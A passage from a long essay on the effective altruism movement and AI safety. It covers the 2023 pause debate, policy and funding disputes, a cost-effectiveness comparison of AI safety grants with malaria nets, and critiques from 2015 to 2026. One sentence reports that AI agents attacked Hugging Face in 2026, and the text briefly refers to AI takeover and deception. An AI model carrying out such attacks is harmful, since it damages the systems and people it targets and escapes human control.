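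No leading company announced a pause. Agreeing to one might not have changed much for OpenAI, since Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) to have started a global conversation, and pointed to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have caused some of this without the letter. But the letter showed that well-known scientists could call for a halt without losing their standing, which many in EA had doubted. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that was easier to agree to because it didn't ask them to do anything. Its one sentence ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and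 nuclear war.

### The case that a pause would do harm

That September the EA Forum hosted a debate on pausing AI development. Nora Belrose, who led the nonprofit EleutherAI's research into how neural networks work, wrote the best-known essay against a pause, *AI pause will likely backfire*. She expected a pause to bring an alignment "winter", in which researchers without stronger models to test their ideas on would come to accept plausible but false speculation as settled. She also expected faster and more sudden progress once the pause ended, and thought that some research would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

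Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, adds the problem of uneven compliance. If America paused and China didn't, America would come out of the pause with the same AI and a smaller lead. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply. Another contributor to the debate feared that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, and thought this would be much worse than a short pause.

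Supporters answered that a pause was a stopgap while governments agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that nobody could assume governments would agree. The supporters still had to say whether a pause would be worth having without an agreement.

Her point about research has some support from Christiano, who found that debate and similar methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. But in 2023 researchers had barely begun to understand GPT-4, and they would not have run out of things to study during a six-month pause. Her point applies better to a long pause, and it weakens as the models available for study become more capable.

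Hiding a large training run is harder than Belrose's argument suggests, because such a run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Better algorithms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a long pause. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years a developer needs a thirty-sixth of the computing power to get the same result. Governments that limited only the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research as well, and few supporters of the 2023 letter had asked for that.

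Some people who had liked regulation in the abstract turned against it once it became possible. A commenter on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* said this was because they had imagined ideal rules, and now had to picture rules written by the governments that had handled Covid and the TikTok ban.

### Seventeen experts on the movement's mistakes

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They included Cotra, Ngo, Belrose, Evan Hubinger, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. McLean asked them, among other things, whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

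| Mistake | Number who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too cosy with those companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

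These numbers are minimums, since McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone. One interviewee spoke in favour of a pause. McLean chose people partly for their range of opinions and partly because they were easy to reach, so the table isn't a representative survey of the field. All the interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, although several interviewees criticised it. Hubinger defended MIRI, saying theory was the best anyone could do before there were capable models to experiment on.

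The interviewees disagreed most about tone. Four thought that some campaigners put people off with extreme or weird views. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, thought the community was too scared to say plainly that AI might take over. Elmore condemned the hope of fixing things through "elite shady back-room deals", and Ngo thought that a group so busy gathering money, secrets and influence shouldn't be surprised when outsiders distrusted it. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* remarked that the list came in two halves, each complaining about the other. That seems right. Some critics want the movement to be less extreme and others want it to be less friendly with AI companies, and no change would satisfy both.

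### Policy work behind the scenes

Quiet policy work began several years before the public calls to stop. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then led the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that also received Open Philanthropy grants for AI work. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute, which places fellows with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices.

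Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in November 2024, said that his team spent almost no time pressing for particular policies. It funded basic research and the training of people, and let grantees argue with one another about what governments should do. His list of progress made behind the scenes included chip export controls, company safety policies, the network of government AI safety institutes, and the EU's draft code of practice for AI companies.

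The export controls fit his account fairly well. CSET researchers had proposed limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and some CSET staff had joined the government before it imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. But officials mainly wanted to stay ahead of China militarily, and might have acted without EA's help. People also dispute whether the controls make AI safer, since they slow one competitor but intensify the rivalry that makes a joint slowdown harder. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much better chip than it could before, in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

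Public advocacy did more to bring about the safety institutes than Muehlhauser's list implies. Britain announced the first in November 2023 and built it out of a taskforce led by the investor Ian Hogarth. Two months before getting that job, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Quiet policy work supplied many of the people who could staff such an institute, but it was the public alarm of spring 2023 that persuaded politicians to want one. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Security", and the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the name of the American institute.

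The EU finished its code of practice in July 2025. The code sets out how developers of the most capable models should assess and limit severe risks, and it is stronger than a company's promise because it rests on a binding law. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, helped lead the drafting. Company policies look weakest, since in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause.

Quiet drafting work on California's AI bills led to a very public fight. The Center for AI Safety received grants from Open Philanthropy, and its sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Most of the leading AI companies opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, protects employees who raise the alarm and requires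 large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to stop development.

### What Good Ventures would pay for

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, so it relied on Open Philanthropy to find and assess grants. In June 2024, Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced a change to this arrangement in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He passed on a statement from Good Ventures, which said it was leaving a handful of smaller areas, worth less than 5% of its annual giving, because it had spread its leaders too thin. Good Ventures stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

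Habryka thought the effect was far larger than 5%. His organisation, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was among those that had lost support. In the April 2025 Aceso Under Glass podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around the turn of 2024. Open Philanthropy could now recommend only projects that were obviously safe for that reputation, he argued, because its staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. He had earlier written that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund AI policy work even slightly right of centre. He said nobody would tell grantees this, and those who said awkward things would simply lose their funding.

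Muehlhauser agreed that Good Ventures had ruled out some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but far less than Habryka claimed. He said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to several other donors, and he thought good projects were scarcer than money, with millions of dollars available to fund them. Habryka answered that those donors turned down most recommendations, and that about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of AI policy, but gave no alternative figure.

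Moskovitz accepted parts of the criticism but objected to the word "reputation". In comments that became anonymous when he later deleted his account, he said that attention, stress and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he felt responsible for whatever he funded. He wanted other donors to take on the work he was dropping. That was a reasonable thing to want, but it was hard on a field with one dominant funder. Grantees who couldn't tell what was forbidden had good reason to avoid anything that might be.

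The limits probably pushed people towards the quiet route, though they didn't create the preference for it. One commenter, who minded political caution much less than Habryka did, said Open Philanthropy had for years tried to restrain people who wanted to speak bluntly to policymakers about the danger, usually because it thought they were too inexperienced. Muehlhauser denied that it punished outspokenness and said several grantees regularly criticised AI companies. A colleague collected examples, but two of the critics listed worked for a Vox section that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

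Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in AI policy were left of centre and called work with conservatives urgent and neglected. But Good Ventures narrowed the range of such work it would fund, and the timing was damaging because Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress shortly afterwards. Good Ventures became open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI work only in October 2025, nine months after Trump took office.

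### Protests, a book and two camps

PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, and its American counterpart under Elmore made the argument through street protests. Both groups stayed small. In 2025 a student complained on the EA Forum that more than 700 people had attended an EA conference, while protests against AI in San Francisco drew fewer than 50. A march to Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. One demand was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else did.

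MIRI gave up on solving the technical problem in time and announced in January 2024 that it would put public communication and policy first. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a treaty that would ban running more than a handful of top AI chips without international monitoring.

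Muehlhauser defends the quiet route, but in response to this message he wanted people who hold Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly. His own view since 2010, before adjusting for other people's opinions, has been that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about how confident anyone can be.

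In October 2025 Tegmark's institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. He concluded that the AI safety community had split into two groups. He said that one wants its own side to reach superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the other wants nobody to race towards it and wants binding standards like those for medicines.

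Tegmark is right that "AI safety" had come to cover people with opposite aims, and that politicians often didn't know it. But Muehlhauser belongs in neither camp, since he expects superintelligence to go badly and wants substantial regulation, but still prefers to work through institutions. Someone who refuses to sign may also just think a ban is unworkable. In an EA Forum poll of 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted one if some warning sign appeared. Only 5% wanted to speed up a safe American lab. The critic who had accused EA of siding with the racers replied that the power lay with large donors and people at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, none of whom had voted.

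### What each route had achieved by early 2026

By early 2026 the quiet route had produced laws, institutions and officials who understood the subject. None of these could stop a company from training a more dangerous model, except perhaps the EU's law, which regulators had not yet used that way. The public route had produced no laws, but it would be unfair to judge it on that alone, because in about three years and with a small fraction of the money it had made extinction a topic that politicians could discuss.

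Bluntness also appeared to work better than the insiders had expected. The campaign group ControlAI contacted legislators directly and talked to them about extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that many experts had advised against it. He thinks most policymakers have never heard the argument, so an organisation that avoids making it to protect its respectability is solving the wrong problem. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules. Politicians risk little by signing up to a campaign, though, and Britain had still not passed such a law.

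Public opinion of AI had worsened considerably. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Most of this opposition came from worries about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks, and neither quiet policy work nor public calls to stop had done much to organise it. The industry was better prepared, and a political fund backed by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million.

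The public route also had risks. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Most people who heard the same warnings responded peacefully, but organisations that tell the public everyone may die have to plan for the few who respond violently.

Muehlhauser called public argument a small but possibly necessary part of the work. He also wrote that the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. If he was right about that, EA had spent very little of its policy money on overcoming that barrier. Most of the money went to people who could draft good rules, rather than to making voters and politicians want them.

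## AI against global poverty and other causes, 2015 to 2026

Money that EA's donors spent on AI research and policy could have bought malaria nets instead. The journalist Dylan Matthews raised that worry after attending one of the movement's large conferences in 2015. He thought of EA as a movement for bednets and cage-free eggs, but most people there wanted to talk to him about AI, and Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk discussed an AI takeover on the main panel. Matthews wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract a movement that could do incredible good for the world's poorest people. He was reporting conversations, though, and EA's funding didn't shift towards AI until much later.

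### Where the money and the people went

Karnofsky made AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016. By 2018, 80,000 Hours ranked it as more pressing than global health. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* criticised this ranking for putting a hypothetical disaster ahead of a real and solvable one. Donors still gave far more to the older causes. According to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), EA donors gave about $416 million in 2019, 44% of it to global health, 13% to farm animals and 10% to AI.

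Members' work had shifted toward AI more than the movement's money had. In a 2019 survey, 18% of the most engaged members' work was on AI, 10% on animals and 6% on global poverty. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders said that AI should ideally get 28% of the movement's combined money and labour, and global poverty 9%. 80,000 Hours guessed that the actual shares were 13% and 30%, and advised anyone torn between global health and an under-resourced cause to choose the under-resourced one.

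The best recent figures come from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, by Moore (2026) of Giving What We Can. Moore groups AI with pandemics and other catastrophic risks, so the table does the same for 2019.

| Donors counted | Global health | Farm animals | Catastrophic risks, including AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 ($416 million) | 44% | 13% | 22% |
| All, 2024 (about $1.2 billion) | – | – | about 20% |
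| All, 2025 (about $2 billion) | about 50% | about 10% | about 30% |
| Coefficient Giving only, 2025 (about $1 billion) | about 35% | about 10% | about 50% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% |

AI alone probably got between 18% and 27% of the 2025 total. The lower figure includes only the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed, and the higher one is right if all the catastrophic-risk money except Coefficient's $65 million for biosecurity went to AI. So AI had not taken over EA's giving by 2025, though AI and related risks made up over half of the giving by EA's largest funder.

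ChatGPT hardly changed these budgets at first. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, little more than the whole movement had spent in 2019. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest grant, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of them are outside EA and some money is counted twice.

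Yearly giving to the older causes also grew between 2019 and 2025, from $185 million to about $1 billion for global health and from $55 million to about $200 million for animals. Moore counted more donors than 80,000 Hours had, so part of the measured growth comes from the wider count, but neither cause shrank. GiveWell (2026) expects to direct close to $1 billion in 2026, up from $427 million in 2025.

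Global health did suffer one serious cut. Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's recommended programmes about $350 million in 2022, but in October 2023 it committed $300 million for the next three years combined. The difference can't all have gone to AI, because Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year were far smaller than the cut. Good Ventures had also become poorer when Meta's shares fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, partly reversed the cut in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The first version of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* also concluded that AI was crowding out global health, but its author withdrew some of those observations after readers supplied missing grants.

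Nobody seems to have published career figures as good as those from 2019. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) draws on surveys from 2015 to 2024, in which members rated how much priority each cause should get. Global poverty led the early surveys, and AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily. MATS, which trains people for AI safety jobs, has also grown, from five fellows at the start to several groups a year of about 100 each.

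### Longtermism and the FTX money

Many EAs moved towards AI because they accepted longtermism. Its central argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, that their lives matter as much as ours, and that some choices made today could affect all of them. A choice that led to extinction would be the clearest example, since it would prevent every later life. Ord made this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill brought it to a much larger audience with *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022.

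By then longtermists had a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance, partly on MacAskill's advice, to give his earnings away. In February 2022 his foundation started the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, and said the fund might give away up to $1 billion that year. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, equal to most of what the whole movement had spent on it in 2019.

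FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned. Many grants made after 11 August had to go back to the bankrupt company, so some researchers lost money they had planned to live on. Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' deposits, so the new money that AI had attracted came at their expense.

The collapse also made longtermism look worse to people who already distrusted it, because they saw a man who talked about expected value on a vast scale and had stolen from his own customers. MacAskill and other leading EAs had always said that good ends don't justify fraud. But several of them had promoted Bankman-Fried for years, and they had misjudged a donor they knew well. None of this affects whether AI is dangerous, but it gave critics a good reason to trust the movement's leaders less when those leaders asked for money for something nobody could check.

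### What AI safety must achieve to match malaria nets

GiveWell (2021), in estimates last updated in November 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity. A net costs only about $6 to deliver, but most of the children who sleep under one would have survived without it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety up to the end of 2024 at $336 million, about 12% of its total giving. The $336 million figure is probably too low, since Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone, which includes training and other support for the field, is half that amount. At $5,000 a life, $336 million would have saved about 67,000 people.

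There are about 8.3 billion people alive. Cutting the chance that AI kills all of them by some amount saves that fraction of 8.3 billion lives on average, so to match the nets, the AI money must have cut it by

$336 million ÷ ($5,000 × 8.3 billion) ≈ 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

At GiveWell's lowest cost per life, the threshold is 12 in a million, and at its highest, 7 in a million. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the threshold by perhaps 40%, because a child saved from malaria has more years left than the average living person. The size of the danger matters more than any of these adjustments. The table shows what share of the total risk the $336 million must have removed to meet the threshold, counting only people alive today.

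| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk the money must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% (Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was slightly higher) | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 5% (Carlsmith in 2021) | 1 part in 6,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 120 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad in 2021) | 40 times the whole risk |

Carlsmith's estimate covers permanent loss of power as well as death, so the first two rows slightly favour AI. Still, to favour spending on AI, someone who puts the risk at 1% needs to believe only that ten years of work by the field's main funder removed a thousandth of that risk. That is why many people who don't especially care about future generations favour it too. Scott Alexander has argued that people who expect to be killed along with everyone else don't need a philosophy about the far future to object.

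The estimate in the last row comes from a review of Carlsmith's report by David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at an Oxford institute that studies EA's priorities. If he is right, removing the danger completely would have been worth much less than the nets. Thorstad particularly doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, because new ideas usually get harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Those are good reasons to lower an estimate, but 0.00002% is one chance in five million, and it is hard to justify that much confidence about a technology that now does a growing share of its developers' own research.

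### Whether the work reduces the risk at all

A malaria charity can count nets and compare death rates, but nobody can measure or check effects on the chance of human extinction in a comparable way. Although GiveWell calls its estimates highly uncertain, it can explain why saving a life costs about $3,500 in one Nigerian state and $6,500 in Togo, and it has begun checking old grants against its original expectations.

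Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) shows the difference. Among the funder's biggest successes, Alexander Berger lists saving more than 100,000 lives through health grants and improving conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. For AI, he lists starting the field early and supporting people who went on to do important work. That may have been very valuable, but it describes what the money paid for without showing how much safer anyone is.

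A better sign came in 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI turned for help to Redwood Research, which Coefficient had supported from early on, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Without that support, OpenAI would have had fewer qualified outsiders to call. But investigating an attack is far from preventing a catastrophe, and some of this work might have happened without EA.

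The history of RLHF suggests that the work may also have done harm. Bensinger puts the chance that EA's overall effect was good at 55%. Suppose the $336 million likewise had a 55% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The average benefit is then a tenth of that amount, so the amount required rises from 8 in a million to about 80. At even odds the average benefit is zero, however large the effect. A reader who has no idea whether the AI grants helped or hurt can therefore still prefer malaria nets, even if they think AI is extremely dangerous.

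Some EAs argue that bed nets lose their value if AI soon kills everyone, since a child saved today would die with the rest. This is true, but a 10% chance of extinction reduces the value of nets by at most about 10%. The argument justifies giving up on nets only for someone who is nearly sure of disaster but still has some hope that money can prevent it.

The average benefit of past grants is also a poor guide to the benefit of the next one. In an example GiveWell invented, the first $1 million of nets saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million, spent where malaria is rarer, saves them at $8,000. The benefit per dollar must also fall in AI safety, where the best researchers get funding first. To match nets at $5,000 a life, the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to commit this year must cut the risk by about 24 in a million. If spending $1 billion on nets raised their cost to $8,000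 a life, the required cut would fall to 15 in a million.

AI safety may lack grantmakers more than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient's staff wrote in May 2026 that each unfilled grantmaking job usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. A reader replied that five well-known groups could each use another $10 million well right away. The staff member answered that some groups could use more money productively but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that nobody had time to assess others. Either way, the unspent money isn't reducing any risk, and malaria charities could have used it.

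Coefficient Giving tells new donors that the AI grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some groups. If so, a donor who doubts that another $100 million from Good Ventures would do much could still reasonably give a smaller sum to a group it won't fund.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

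Longtermists think 8 in a million is much too high a threshold, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use a deliberately cautious figure of 10^14 future people, or about 12,000 for each person alive now. With that many future people, even a cut in risk of less than one in a billion would be enough for $336 million to match the nets. Almost any project that plausibly reduces the risk would then do more good than almost anything done for people alive today.

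Matthews had objected to this kind of calculation in 2015. He wrote that nobody can tell whether a donation cuts the risk by one part in 10^17 or one part in 10^67, and that with enough future people the first would be a brilliant use of money and the second would be worthless. Scott Alexander replied that nobody had grounds for a number as extreme as the second. His reply is fair, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. And if a grant makes extinction slightly more likely, longtermists have to count that as a far greater harm than anyone else does, because they count so many future people.

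Thorstad has a more technical objection. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same, *r*, in every century, and each century of human life is worth *v*. If humanity survives this century, the total value of this century and all later ones is, on average,

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v* ÷ *r*

Ord puts the risk this century, from all causes, at 1 in 6. If it stayed at that level every century, surviving this one would be worth six centuries of human life on average, far fewer than 12,000. With about as many people in each century as are alive today, the threshold would fall from 8 in a million to a little over 1 in a million.

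Under the same formula, the value of reducing this century's risk doesn't depend on how high that risk is. Removing a fraction *f* of the risk lowers it by *f* × *r*, and multiplying that by *v* ÷ *r* gives *f* × *v*, so *r* cancels out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk is high or low, and removing it entirely is worth only one century. Stressing how dangerous the world is doesn't strengthen the case for reducing that danger, because if the world stays dangerous, something else will probably kill the people who are saved.

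Longtermists usually answer that the risk won't stay high. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives, perhaps because well-designed AI will protect it or because people will have settled other planets. Thorstad finds the arguments for this weak. He is right that the enormous estimates of future people depend on it, since counting trillions of them requires a reason to expect thousands of safe centuries. The most common reason is that AI will go extremely well unless it goes extremely badly.

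For AI, the dispute over future people probably matters less than it does for most risks. If the risk is several per cent, saving people alive today is reason enough to work on it, provided the work helps. If Thorstad's estimate is right, even his own six centuries wouldn't be enough to justify the work. The dispute matters most to those who think the danger is real but very small, and for choosing between projects, since a longtermist may prefer one that prevents extinction to one that prevents a disaster people could recover from.

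### The bait-and-switch charge

Techdirt's article on EA's "bait-and-switch" draws on the work of Mollie Gleiberman, who studied the movement at the University of Antwerp. She argues that EA's inner circle cared more about AI and the far future than about global poverty from the beginning. On this view, the malaria nets made the movement respectable and so drew people to a cause that few would have joined if they had heard about it first.

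The charge is weak when applied to donors, because all the money that GiveWell moves goes to global health and donors can see which charities get it. The charge is stronger when applied to people who gave their careers to the movement. By 2019 the most engaged members did three times as much work on AI as on poverty, and leaders wanted resources divided in about the same ratio. 80,000 Hours noticed the mismatch at the time and said that EAs should bear it in mind when deciding what counts as "representative" introductory material.

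But a change in priorities isn't necessarily deceptive. Many leading EAs changed their minds, and Karnofsky and Berger did so in public. Someone who joined to do the most good, and heard openly from the start that the answer might change, wasn't deceived when it did. The movement's introduction, *What are the best ways to help others?*, says that EA "isn’t about just one topic". That is true of where its money goes, but a newcomer could reasonably expect to be told which topic most of its leaders think comes first, too.

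### Harms that AI already does

Timnit Gebru's objection concerns which dangers of AI deserve attention. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Gebru and three colleagues who had written an earlier paper with her on language models replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they had built and answer for the results.

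Gebru's criticism concerns AI research rather than whether EA should have bought more bed nets. She thinks rich donors who fear an imaginary machine have shaped what AI researchers study, and that talk of godlike AI helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and their choices look inevitable. People who face biased software today can't wait for a theory of superintelligence, and they rarely get to choose what funders pay for.

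In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with about 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, testing whether alarm about human extinction distracts people from AI's other harms. Reading about AI as a threat to human survival made people more worried about that threat, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more anyway. The experiments measured people's opinions after they read a news item, so they don't show whether a grantmaker or a minister with limited time neglects one problem for the other.

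Gebru's charge about funding is harder to dismiss. In 2023, a young researcher could get EA money much more easily for work on deception in future models than for work on faulty welfare software. EA's funders would answer that faulty welfare software affects fewer people and that governments and other foundations can pay for that work. They may be right about how many people it affects. The machine Gebru called imaginary in 2022 has since become less imaginary, and its builders' power over everyone else is now a central worry for both camps. Rules that require companies to disclose what their models do and let outsiders test them would serve both.

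### 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI and MacAskill's answer

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. AI had topped its list of priorities for almost a decade, but the organization had kept advising people on other causes. It now thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It would keep its existing articles on other problems on its website, but most new work would be about AI.

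This was a reasonable decision for an organisation with those beliefs. But 80,000 Hours was also one of the main ways people discovered EA, and members who wanted broad priorities feared that newcomers would see EA as a movement about AI. A student who cared about malaria or factory farming would have to look elsewhere for advice. The year before, the Centre for Effective Altruism had promised to stay "principles-first", meaning it would promote EA's way of thinking rather than any one cause. That promise was harder to keep once the movement's best-known career adviser had chosen to focus on AI.

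Some critics of the shift have since changed their minds. A former researcher at Giving What We Can had opposed both 80,000 Hours' earlier emphasis on longtermism and its turn to AGI, fearing that they would put people off. In 2026, after seeing how fast AI was improving and how much work remained, the researcher thought much of that opposition had been mistaken.

MacAskill tried to settle the argument in October 2025 with an essay on effective altruism in the age of AGI. He wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade away now that AI safety has its own institutions or go back to focusing on global health and animals. This would include problems that most AI safety groups neglect, such as what character AI systems should have, whether they can suffer, whether a few people could use them to seize power, and who gets to use resources in space. He thought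 people trained to follow arguments to odd conclusions would be unusually useful on these problems, often more useful than another technical safety researcher. He also wanted work on health and animals to continue.

The essay is a good answer to people who fear that EA will end up recruiting for AI companies. It is a weaker answer to those who want EA to work on a broad range of causes, as it used to, because nearly all the priorities it adds are within AI. Someone who doubts that AGI is close, or that anyone can influence how it goes, has reason to doubt the new priorities too.

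Coefficient's older causes have gained from AI. In October 2026 the funder said that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default give its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Manifund reports that these gifts could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the value of the shares is uncertain. Anthropic's staff may give much more to global health if they keep their pledges.

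### Matthews changes his mind

In 2026, eleven years after the conference, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. Chris Olah, whom he had met there, had gone on to create much of the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell had shaped Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris had founded Redwood Research. Matthews had dismissed their concerns mainly because so few people shared them. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now concluded that these groups were much worse at prediction than he had thought. Karnofsky had made the same mistake about AI researchers in 2012.

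Matthews said the people he met in 2015 had been right to take seriously that AI might soon transform the world, and that he now gives their strange predictions more credit. He didn't say they had all been right about the details, and they disagreed among themselves. He still doubts some of their predictions, such as AI-run robot factories in the desert. He now works for Coefficient, so he has an interest in its choices looking wise, although he moved there from a career in which admitting this error was embarrassing.

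Some readers took his admission to settle more than it does. One commenter accepted that the AI safety community had been right about AI's progress, but saw little evidence that it had made AI safer. The commenter argued that companies want to understand and control their products anyway, and that films had been warning about rebellious machines since 1968. On this view, EA might have done more good and put off fewer people if it had kept to malaria nets and hen welfare.

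Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, independent testers such as METR, and thousands of people trained to work on the problem. Someone else objected that these were steps towards safety, while the sceptic had asked about safety itself. A defender replied that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That fairly explains why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement that the sceptic and the defender had before Matthews wrote.

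henryaj drew a darker comparison, with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues not to publish, and only pressed the American government to build a bomb when he feared that Germany was building one. In henryaj's view, the EAs who saw early how powerful language models could become skipped the first step. The comparison is unfair to the many who never worked on those models, and to MIRI, which stopped publishing most of its research. But it identifies what Matthews left out. Two of the three people he named as proof of the movement's foresight had helped to build Claude.

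## The 2026 dispute over whether the movement did more harm than good

In April 2026 somebody asked Bensinger why he gave EA only about a 55% chance of having reduced the risk from AI. He answered on X, and the argument that followed drew in Scott Alexander, Buck Shlegeris, Oliver Habryka and many others who had known one another for years. Habryka was upset enough to consider giving up his work. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #164* that most of the people involved had not behaved well, but he was glad they were arguing in public.

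### Spin, modesty and the burden of proof

Bensinger complained that EA had supplied money and staff to two of the leading AI companies, but most of his post was about how EAs think. He accused them of working out how to spin things instead of just saying what they thought, and of being modest only when it suited them. He said that when EAs disliked a conclusion, such as the need to speak out now, they would reply that the future is hard to predict and that arguments have a terrible record in AI.

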